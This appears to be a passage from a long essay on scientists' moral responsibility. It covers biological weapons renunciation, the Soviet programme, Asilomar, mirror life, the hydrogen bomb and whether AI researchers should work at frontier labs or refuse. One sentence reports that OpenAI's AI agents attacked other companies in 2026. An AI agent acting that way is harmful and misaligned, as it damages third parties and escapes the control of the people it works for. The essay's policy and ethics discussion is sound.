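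Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, discusses an oath for mathematicians in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* and calls it "Necessary, but not sufficient". He has put his own effort into teaching. In 2015, on a day when employers were recruiting in his faculty, he spent the last nine minutes of a lecture on who might end up using the students' skills and how to answer an employer who says someone else will do the work. The students applauded, and several told him no one in the faculty had talked to them about ethics before. He has lectured on the subject every year since 2016 and published the full course notes in October 2026. The notes cover obedience to authority and the pressure to conform at work, and they set out ten stages of a responsible project, starting with deciding whether to begin it. The course is optional and has no exam, so it probably reaches the students who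 already care most.

Professional bodies have started to revise their codes with AI in mind. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code of conduct in April 2026 and named the rise of AI among the new challenges facing its members. DeepMind's London staff want a refusal clause that would bind their employer, which a professional code does not do.

Case 65-12 suggests how a code for AI researchers could work without an agreed safety standard. A researcher who believed a training run was unsafe would give her reasons to independent evaluators and stay off the run until they answered. For the rule to work, companies would have to give those evaluators real access, as Anthropic has begun to do. Enough researchers would also have to adopt the rule that a company could not staff the run without them, which will become harder as AI agents take over more of the work and companies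 need fewer researchers.

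## Biological weapons and research that scientists gave up

If one scientist refuses to do a piece of work, somebody else may do it, but a rule that the whole profession follows can stop it. In Williams's example, George was told that a keener chemist would take the post if he refused it. If chemists in general had refused such posts, nobody would have taken his place. Biologists have tried several times to give up whole lines of work, with mixed results.

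Abandoning a whole line of research needs a stronger reason than turning down one job, because it also gives up whatever good the research might have done. The reason is strong enough when the thing being developed is so dangerous that even careful people can't make it safe, and when there is another way to get most of the benefits. A weapon that spreads disease meets both conditions, but research on a vaccine against the same disease doesn't, even if it uses many of the same techniques.

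### The American renunciation

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, partly out of fear that its enemies had one. The bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury led research on airborne infection at Camp Detrick in Maryland. In 1949 he published *Peace or Pestilence*, which warned the public against biological warfare. Like Rotblat, he turned against the work he had joined in wartime. The programme continued without him, as the Manhattan Project had without Rotblat.

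The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had more effect as an adviser than as a campaigner. He had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), but the petition didn't end the programme. In 1969 President Nixon asked his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to look into the matter, and Kissinger happened to meet Meselson, a former colleague, at an airport.

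That September, Meselson sent Kissinger a memorandum arguing that the country would be safer without these weapons. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the argument was that an American programme would pioneer a technology that would then leak out, and other states could copy it. On this view, the leader's own work arms its rivals, which reverses the race argument. Zarkesh's charge that Anthropic helps Chinese developers follows the same reasoning.

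On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile, keeping only defensive research. He had not yet decided about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) urged Kissinger to group them with biological weapons, and Nixon did so in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson with the decision on toxins. It credits the earlier decision to both Meselson and the National Security Council, which overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary.

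Nixon gave up biological weapons when the US programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The United States could do without them because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Poorer countries had more to gain from a new weapon of mass destruction, so the United States had good reason not to develop one that they could adopt.

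Britain had proposed an international ban, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It came into force in March 1975 and forbids countries to develop, produce or possess biological weapons, but it has no effective way to check whether they comply.

### Inside the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly broke it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that the idea came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-known biochemist. Ovchinnikov had read Western work on molecular genetics and persuaded sceptical military leaders that it could be used to make new weapons. He later obtained the equivalent of about $100 million for a new institute. By the time the Soviet Union collapsed, about 60,000 people worked on biological weapons. If Alibek is right about how it began, the programme might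 have been much smaller if a few leading biologists had refused to promote it.

Vladimir Pasechnik was 38 when he was offered his own institute in Leningrad in 1975. It belonged to Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that carried out much of the weapons research. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) published his first interview, in which he said that nobody told him directly what the institute was for. He worked it out from top-secret documents, and learned only after leaving the country that the work broke a treaty.

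Biopreparat divided the work among different sites, which made it easier for scientists not to ask questions. Pasechnik's institute was in the middle of Leningrad, so his staff studied harmless substitutes. Other laboratories handled the dangerous agents, and the animal tests took place on a remote island. A junior scientist at the institute could work for years without touching anything lethal.

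These arrangements excuse the junior staff more than they excuse Pasechnik. He had read the secret papers, and the convention was a public document. In 1984 Biopreparat's leaders ordered more intensive work, and he stayed another five years. He said disgust and a wish to help stop the programme finally led him to defect on a business trip in 1989. Many of his colleagues were more cynical. They told him that their jobs paid well and "there is no reason for us to change it".

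Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was a physician who had sworn to do no harm. He rose to first deputy director of Biopreparat, with the privileges of a senior army officer. He wrote that he knew his results could be used to kill people but couldn't reconcile this with "the pleasure I derived from research".

He also believed the Americans were doing the same. Soviet officials told their scientists that the convention was only a cover for a continuing American programme, and a scientist who believed this could see his own deceit as self-defence. In PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, Alibek calls himself a strong supporter of the Soviet programme who thought it his responsibility to keep British and American scientists from discovering it.

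In December 1991 Alibek visited the suspected American sites with a Russian delegation and found them abandoned. He recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that a general had told subordinates in the group he would fire them if they found no evidence of an offensive programme. Alibek reported that there wasn't one, resigned from the army within weeks and moved to the United States in 1992. "We were the victims of our own gullibility," he wrote. He came to believe that the most senior Soviet officials had known the truth all along. If he is right, they continued to present the American programme as a threat after it had ended, which went further than General Groves's attempt to keep quiet about the collapse of the German threat.

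The New York Review's critic was less forgiving and wrote that Alibek gave little thought to the people his weapons would have killed and "merely changed to the winning side". The timing supports that suspicion, because the Soviet Union dissolved in the same month that he visited America. Still, people who had inspected the Soviet sites told the critic that the memoir, though often inaccurate, did not exaggerate the size of the programme.

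Leaving could be dangerous. Alibek describes an engineer called Markin who got permission to retire to a collective farm, where the KGB kept watch on him. Later, Alibek's superior told him gleefully that Markin had been drinking, gone for a swim and never come back. Alibek asked whether somebody had murdered Markin and got no answer.

### What the two departures changed

Western governments had suspected the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme since 1979, when a leak from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Pasechnik could describe the programme from the inside. According to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, Western officials were cautious about his information at first because they knew little about him, but it enabled the British prime minister, John Major, to confront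 Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991.

The United States and Britain had already protested formally in May 1990. Alibek took the written denial to the Soviet foreign ministry, where a deputy minister, Victor Karpov, said he knew that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation on the programme's history from CISSM (2019), a University of Maryland research centre. British and American inspectors arrived in January 1991. Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's evidence after his own defection. In April 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and banned it.

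Alibek told Frontline that the dismantling of the programme began because of Western pressure, which became severe in 1989. It is hard to say how complete the dismantling was. In August 1992 the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to Moscow that parts of the programme seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. By 2000 the agreed visits had lapsed, and three former Soviet facilities were still closed to foreigners.

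The Soviet programme grew enormously in the 14 years between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. Meselson later proposed making it an international crime for anyone to knowingly give substantial help to a biological weapons programme. The critic thought the idea worth exploring but noted that a totalitarian state may leave its scientists no choice. Markin's story shows how serious that difficulty is. A fair law would have to excuse people who acted under real threats, but it would not have to excuse an ambitious volunteer like Ovchinnikov.

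Frontier AI companies also divide work among many teams, pay very well and justify their speed by pointing to rivals' progress, which their own staff can't see directly. But AI researchers can resign without fearing for their lives. They can also read criticism of their employers every day, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for them than it was for Pasechnik's junior staff.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

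In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments. Only a few laboratories could do this work, and as far as anyone knows they all observed the pause.

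About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their safeguards to the danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, issued guidelines that formed the basis of American biosafety rules for nearly 50 years. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy covering all biological hazards.

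The scientists at Asilomar gave up little, though people often cite it as a model for AI. They delayed some experiments for a matter of months, and the safeguards gave them a way to resume. A pause would also have been harder to arrange later, once investors were waiting for results. Herbert Boyer, one of the letter's signers, co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make products with the technique.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. While the scientists there discussed accidents, the Soviet biological weapons programme was setting out to use genetic engineering. An open agreement among researchers who trust one another can prevent careless work but cannot stop people working in secret.

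### The warning against mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the reversed forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the predators that limit bacterial populations. If it escaped and spread, it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and there might be no way to get rid of it.

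In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The warning was harder to dismiss because it came from people who might have done the work. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that one of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells herself. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* also lists George Church and John Glass, whose teams have built some of the most heavily engineered cells in existence.

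Researchers considered designing mirror bacteria that could survive only in a laboratory. Two of them explained in Think Global Health that this might prevent accidents but not misuse, because once anyone knew how to build the bacteria, someone else could remove the safeguard. They knew of nobody who was still trying to make mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

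More than 300 people attended a meeting in Paris that June, in person or online. One of the 38 authors described it in Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* and reported widespread agreement that mirror organisms should never be created. Several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to make them, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

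Governments have started to turn this restraint into rules. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The policy bars federal funding for work on mirror life, and researchers who break it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that no government has yet outlawed the research and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage. The United States would need a new law to control privately funded work.

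Some scientists think the warning overstates the danger. Dr Perrin, an immunologist, objected that it said too little about how the immune system might respond and how many existing drugs might help (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). If Perrin is right, the risk may be smaller than the warning suggests. But researchers can study both questions without building the organism, and if someone built it and Perrin turned out to be wrong, the mistake might be impossible to undo.

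Mirror life was also unusually easy to give up. The main practical hope was to use mirror bacteria to make long-lasting drugs, and chemists can already make some mirror molecules without them. A mirror bacterium was 10 to 30 years away and would cost about half a billion dollars to make, according to an estimate in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025). Adamala gave up a long-term goal, but no company had a product that depended on it.

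Deciding where research should stop is harder. BBC Science Focus explained in July 2026 that some biologists make mirror molecules as possible drugs and others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Both kinds of research are useful, but progress in both brings a mirror cell closer even if nobody intends to make one. The author who described the Paris meeting suggests allowing work on small mirror molecules, restricting stocks of larger ones, and having an international body watch for unusual purchases.

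### Four conditions, applied to AI

These cases suggest that a field can more easily give up a line of work when few people are able to do it and when it has little military or commercial value that can't be had another way. It also helps if the boundary between permitted and forbidden work is clear and there is some way to check that nobody is crossing it.

| | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
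|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A small number of states | A few laboratories | Nobody known to be trying | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Low value | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | High, but a short pause cost little | Low, because mirror molecules offer many of the benefits | Very high |
| Clear line | Fairly clear, though defensive research blurs it | Clear, because the letter named certain experiments | Clear for a finished bacterium, unclear before that | Unclear, because models improve by degrees |
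| Way to verify | None in the convention | Colleagues and funders | Possible checks on materials | Possible checks on data centres |

A sceptic could say that frontier AI meets almost none of these conditions. It comes closest to meeting the first, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and each depends on a limited number of experienced pretraining researchers. If most of these researchers refused to work on a certain kind of training run, the companies would struggle to replace them quickly. But the researchers may not keep this leverage, because other developers can learn from the leading companies' models and AI agents are taking over more of the research.

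AI is least like these cases in the value of what would be given up. Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he gave up biological ones, and drug researchers can do without mirror bacteria, but there is no obvious substitute for a general-purpose model that writes software and does research. Many of the people who would have to refuse to build such models also own shares in the companies, and governments fear that a rival country will get ahead.

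Drawing a line is also difficult. A limit on the computing used to train a model would be easy to state, but better methods get more capability from the same computing each year. A limit on what a model can do would address the danger more directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Researchers could instead refuse to let AI systems design their successors without human control. That is closer to the line against mirror life, because it identifies a particular thing nobody should build. But AI agents already do much of the companies' research work, so a company could approach the line in small steps and deny at each step that it had crossed the line.

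Biologists have had a similar problem with defensive research. Alibek uses the term "dark zones" for work whose results could serve either defence or attack, and says that an outsider can't tell its real purpose by looking at it. The Biological Weapons Convention still bans offensive weapons. A ban can therefore be worthwhile even when the line between defence and attack is unclear, though inspection becomes more important.

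### Watching the data centres

The biggest advantage that limits on frontier AI would have over limits on biological weapons is that inspection would be much easier. A biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, and the Soviet Union put some production in mobile plants to hide it from inspectors. A company training a frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips, a large building to house them and a lot of electricity. Governments could look for unexplained power use, send inspectors to the largest sites and require chip makers to record their sales.

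Inspectors would need access to records of the computations as well as a count of the chips, because a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an old one for customers. Companies and armies would be reluctant to give that access. Inspectors would also have to keep up with improvements in efficiency, since a model that takes a huge data centre to train this year may need a much smaller one later. And they would have to catch a forbidden training run before it finished, because anyone who has the weights can copy them.

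Even good inspections would not solve the problem of value, because a company that expects to gain from racing has no reason to agree to them. If its managers came to share Bengio's view of the danger, they would mainly need assurance that their rivals would stop too, and inspectors could provide that.

Adamala and her colleagues gave up their goal after deciding that its dangers outweighed its benefits, and it helped that no one else was close to reaching it. Many AI researchers already think their work carries a serious risk of catastrophe, but their rivals are close and the technology is useful now. If they all promised to stop frontier research, the promise would be hard to keep under present conditions. They would give up much less by promising not to hand the design of new models over to AI systems, with inspections of the largest data centres to back up the promise.

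Such a promise would be worth more if researchers made it before their companies had such a system to sell, and OpenAI is already trying to build one.

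## Staying inside to influence the work

A promise not to hand AI research over to machines would need people inside the companies to argue for it. A researcher who stays to do that also keeps contributing to the work, so her defence for staying depends on how much she achieves by arguing.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more time to complain. But complaints usually work only if the person might leave, because managers can safely ignore someone who will stay whatever they do.

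In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to leave can be. After the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The employees used their power to restore Altman, but they could also have used it to make the company more careful.

Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to go. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The most dissatisfied customers had switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and public money covered the lost revenue, so the managers had little reason to improve. If an AI company's most worried researchers resign and investors keep paying for replacements, its managers may simply hear fewer objections.

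A researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in the world that its models affect, whereas someone who stops using a railway can also stop caring about it. That gives the researcher a reason to stay and push for change. Hirschman saw that people easily misuse this reason. Officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in President Johnson's government, where colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them. As the policy got worse, each official could claim to be preventing more harm by staying.

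### The advice that Truman rejected

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials proposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The committee met for two days in October. Eight of its nine members attended, and none endorsed the proposal (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

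The same report recommended more effort on atomic bombs for battlefield use and suggested that the country could produce more material for them, so the advisers were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general. They gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but they objected that its power had no upper limit and that using it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

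The advisers disagreed about whether the refusal should have conditions. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in one annex that nobody should ever produce a Super. They replied to the race argument that an American Super wouldn't deter the Soviets from building their own, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals if the Soviets used one. In the other annex, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

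In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) passed the question to President Truman on behalf of the commission he chaired. Three of the five commissioners opposed building the bomb for the time being, while the other two wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly and build it if the talks failed. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead.

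This opposition weakened over the winter. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that by late January Smyth had hinted that he might support the bomb, and another commissioner no longer knew what he thought. Truman approved the programme on 31 January 1950 in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein consider his decision virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations and the pressure from Congress and the public. Polls showed 73 percent support, although about half of those asked would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

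Truman also ordered officials to release no further information about the bomb without his approval. The commission then barred its employees and consultants from discussing even the unclassified technical facts. After losing the argument in private, the advisers could no longer freely make their case to the public. Some asked whether they should resign, though by then a threat to resign could not have affected Truman's choice. Lilienthal urged them to stay.

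### Why Hans Bethe went back

Edward Teller, the Super's most determined supporter, needed physicists. In an interview on Web of Stories, he recalled that Fermi told him, "I will not work on it". Teller therefore went to Hans Bethe, his wartime chief at Los Alamos, who also refused at first. Because Bethe had stayed out of the project, he was free to attack it in public. Three days after Truman's announcement, he and eleven other physicists asked the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. In *Scientific American* that April, he accepted that it might be better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but argued that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy both.

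Bethe started working on the bomb that summer. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, given at a security hearing in 1954, he said he had joined mainly in the hope of proving the weapon impossible. This was a good reason, since a convincing proof would have made the country safer than the bomb could. But in the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work. Bethe then decided that the United States should have the weapon first and as soon as possible, and he led the theoretical work on it.

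Garwin and von Hippel quote his later explanation in *In Memoriam*. He said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that by being around Los Alamos he might "still be a force for disarmament". He added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". Influence may have been a lesser reason at the time, because it wasn't the main motive he gave in 1954, though a security hearing was a poor place to mention disarmament. His original reason for joining had lapsed and he found new ones, much as the Manhattan Project turned to a new enemy after Germany.

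There is little sign that Bethe restrained the hydrogen bomb programme from inside. In *Hans in War and Peace*, Garwin and Gottfried (2005) quote a secret history he wrote in 1954, in which he called the bomb's development "a calamity" and said that after Truman's decision he cooperated as well as he could. Bethe also testified that more people couldn't have sped up the work between January 1950 and early 1951, because the available design was so unpromising. His refusal to work on the bomb would therefore have mattered most after the breakthrough, but by then he had agreed to take part.

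Bethe's influence came later and on other questions. He joined President Eisenhower's science advisory committee in 1957 and proposed a study of whether the United States could verify a ban on nuclear tests. He chaired the study, which designed the first verification system. In 1958 an international conference of experts agreed that 180 monitoring stations could detect underground explosions above five kilotons. Teller and his colleagues then argued that a country could muffle a much larger explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. Bethe checked the physics and conceded that they were right in principle, although this hurt the treaty he wanted. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

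He had more success against missile defence. In 1968 he and the physicist Richard Garwin published an article explaining how cheap decoys could defeat the proposed system. Hundreds of physicists used it to brief their communities and Congress, and the system's loss of support helped push President Nixon into signing the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

Bethe probably didn't have to help build the hydrogen bomb to achieve this. His wartime work had already made him eminent, and the 1968 article persuaded people because outsiders could read it. Rabi also advised Eisenhower, without having joined the design work at Los Alamos. But cooperating may have protected Bethe's access, since the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the bomb. The weapons physicist York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the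 advisers of 1949 had been basically correct. Bethe agreed, saying in 1983 that the hydrogen bomb had been unnecessary. In 1995 he called on scientists in every country to stop working on nuclear weapons and said that individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills".

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 despite his double-digit estimate of the risk from AI. He says that Anthropic could cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

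He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, but that doesn't decide the matter for him, because he could work for a harmful company if his own work there did good. He accepts that a new employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to do harm, but a particular job can be an exception. Schindler's factories are an extreme example, because they served a far worse cause than any AI company does.

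Taking part might be wrong even if it has good results. On this question, Carlsmith relies on a strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, are right to work there. His intuition is weak evidence because he was about to join an AI company himself, and it wouldn't persuade Kutz, who would hold employees accountable for what they do together. But it shows that "this company is harmful" can't settle whether it is right to work there without a further argument about the job.

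Carlsmith's job is to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He himself raises the serious objection that better instructions won't help much if the main danger comes from models that ignore them. He replies that a model could also cause a disaster while following its instructions, and that the boundary between obeying and disobeying may turn out to be unclear. After years of writing about frontier companies from outside, he also wants to see for himself how one works.

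People may trust Anthropic more because Carlsmith, a philosopher known for worrying about extinction, has gone to work there. He published his reasons for joining partly to prevent this, and lists his disagreements with the company. That helps people who read the post, but many will learn only that he took the job. One commenter found that the post gave "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" but reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight than the first commenter did.

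Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he would be free to say publicly. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally tells the communications staff what he plans to publish. Truman's advisers had no comparable arrangement. Carlsmith admits that confidential information, social pressure and lack of time could still keep him quiet, and he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

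Owning shares in the company creates a further conflict of interest, especially for someone whose safety advice could lower the share price. Carlsmith plans to live so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall. He says he will resign if he concludes that joining was a mistake, though he thinks he is more likely to leave for better work elsewhere.

These conditions are sincere but vague. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked under what circumstances it should. Without an answer, neither Carlsmith nor anyone else can easily tell when Anthropic should drop out.

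### The case for safety posts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and explained why to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He is married to Anthropic's president, and he admits that this gives him a large financial stake and means nobody would see him as independent no matter where he worked. He thinks a competitive frontier company can reduce risk by making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, making responsibility an advantage in recruiting, and telling the world what its models can do.

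Karnofsky compares pushing AI companies to adopt safety measures with campaigning for farm animals. Laws against factory farming were hard to pass, but protesters quickly got food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, because the change was cheap. He thinks about half of the companies, perhaps more, have kept their promises. He expects AI companies to accept many safety measures that don't make them fall behind in the race. Carlsmith is similarly wary of plans that rely on Anthropic accepting large commercial losses. If they are right, insiders are likely to win only the safety measures that let their company keep up with its competitors.

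Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies would all like to slow down but are trapped in a race. He thinks several of Anthropic's rivals don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.

That was in July 2025, more than a year before the heads of rival companies backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Supporting a slowdown in public is easy, but it is some evidence that rivals are more willing to cooperate than Karnofsky thought. His estimate is also weakened by the fact that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, would lose much of its staff if the people who share his worries left the industry.

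80,000 Hours argues more narrowly that technical safety, security and policy roles can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall, because they address particular dangers and few people have the skills for them. It tells readers not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture or decisions, and to treat any such influence as a bonus.

### The case against joining

Opponents think even safety staff misjudge how companies will use their work. Engineers can use tests for dangerous abilities to learn what to improve, and some plans for supervising advanced AI depend on first building systems that match human researchers. A contract may also prevent people from taking an important safety discovery elsewhere.

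Opponents of working at frontier AI companies are especially sceptical about steering a company from within. A newcomer would have to win an influential post without adopting the company's outlook, push against its commercial interests, and survive the reaction long enough to get results. Senior staff would also see the most sensitive information first. Opponents add that anyone a frontier company would hire can probably do useful research elsewhere. They say applicants should ask which company would notice that its safety plan was failing and stop, and they believe none would.

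This is a strong argument against an ordinary recruit who expects to change the company's direction, but it is less convincing as a claim about everyone. Carlsmith went straight into work on how Claude should behave, though few applicants have a comparable reputation. And even if the company keeps training larger models, it doesn't follow that a security engineer there fails to protect the weights.

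### What insiders have changed

The clearest evidence of influence is that companies copy one another's rules. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 linking more dangerous abilities to stricter safeguards, and by the following year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. This supports Karnofsky's first route, but a framework is easy to adopt, and a company can later weaken it.

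Critics have accused Anthropic of doing so. Carlsmith reports complaints that the company failed to define some promised warning tests in time, and that it narrowed a rule against theft of the weights to exclude employees with access to them. He hadn't studied the details and thought the changes might be reasonable, but he concluded that voluntary policies are limited, especially as competition increases. A few months later, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause.

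Companies have sometimes slowed down to their own disadvantage. Carlsmith believes Anthropic did so in its early years to avoid pushing the frontier, before it abandoned that restraint. OpenAI paused some training in July 2026 after its agents attacked other companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Safety staff may have shaped the response, but it took an attack to prompt it. Anthropic decided to delay its next pretraining run after months of resignations and public criticism, so people who stayed can't claim all the credit for that either.

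Judging how much credit insiders deserve requires knowing what they asked for, what the company gave up to agree, and what managers would have done without them. Outsiders seldom learn this unless a dispute becomes public, as Alex Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind over military contracts did. The evidence so far fits the prediction that companies readily accept safety measures that require little sacrifice, but accept more demanding ones mainly under pressure.

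### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attacks, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

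SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and there were 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both of their companies endorsed the statement. An early count compared the signatories with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

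| Company | Share of staff who signed | Employees | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's higher share may reflect greater concern among its staff, but signing was also easier once their chief executive had signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a saved copy of the list in which 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others probably feared the consequences of speaking up, even though the request was mild.

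Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought it played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapsing or more than 90 percent, the authorities would close it, and the engineers wouldn't begin their statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

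The statement gave officials unusually good evidence that people inside competing companies shared the same fear. But nobody who signed it promised to stop working if the government or the companies did nothing, and Hirschman thought the threat to leave is what gives voice its force. The signers also asked the US government to act first. That September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together themselves. Even when each side asks the other to start, a company's staff can press their own managers to offer a rival terms for working together.

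### Testing one's own judgement

Suppose Ruth persuades the company to give her a safety post instead of the pretraining job. Her work would also help the company move faster, which over three years would raise the risk of extinction by 2 in a million. She hopes to change one decision, which would lower the risk by 100 in a million. She breaks even if her chance of success is 2 percent, and at 5 percent she lowers the risk by 3 in a million on balance.

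But she won't be senior enough to change that decision for three years. If each year there is a 20 percent chance that pay or company opinion changes her mind and she stops pressing for the change, the chance that she is still trying after three years is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Her chance of success then falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent, and the benefit falls from 3 units to about 0.6. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest loss of independence can remove most of the case for staying.

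To test the effect of money, Ruth can ask herself before joining whether she would accept the post at the nonprofit's salary. Later, she can write down her view of a safety decision before working out how the decision would affect the share price. Savings that cover a year's expenses would also make resignation a real option. A company could look for the same effect among its staff by comparing their anonymous risk estimates with the number of shares they hold. Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned counts against the simple theory that wealth makes people complacent, though senior staff may also know more or feel freer to speak.

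Her colleagues' influence is harder to separate from good evidence, because they may know things outsiders don't. She can record her estimate of the risk every few months, along with the evidence that changed it, and compare notes with a friend who started with similar views and stayed outside. If both estimates fall, public events may explain the change, but if only hers falls and she can't name the evidence, she should suspect that her surroundings influenced her.

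The hardest error to catch is the one Hirschman described. If the company improves, she can say that her influence is working, and if it gets worse, she can say that it needs her more. She therefore has to decide beforehand what would count against staying. She might write that she will leave if any of these things happens:

- The company drops outside testing before release and doesn't restore it within three months.
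- After 18 months she can't name a decision that her team changed at a real cost to the company.
- Managers stop her from publicly disagreeing about matters that aren't confidential.
- Rivals offer to slow down under terms that inspectors could check, and the company refuses.

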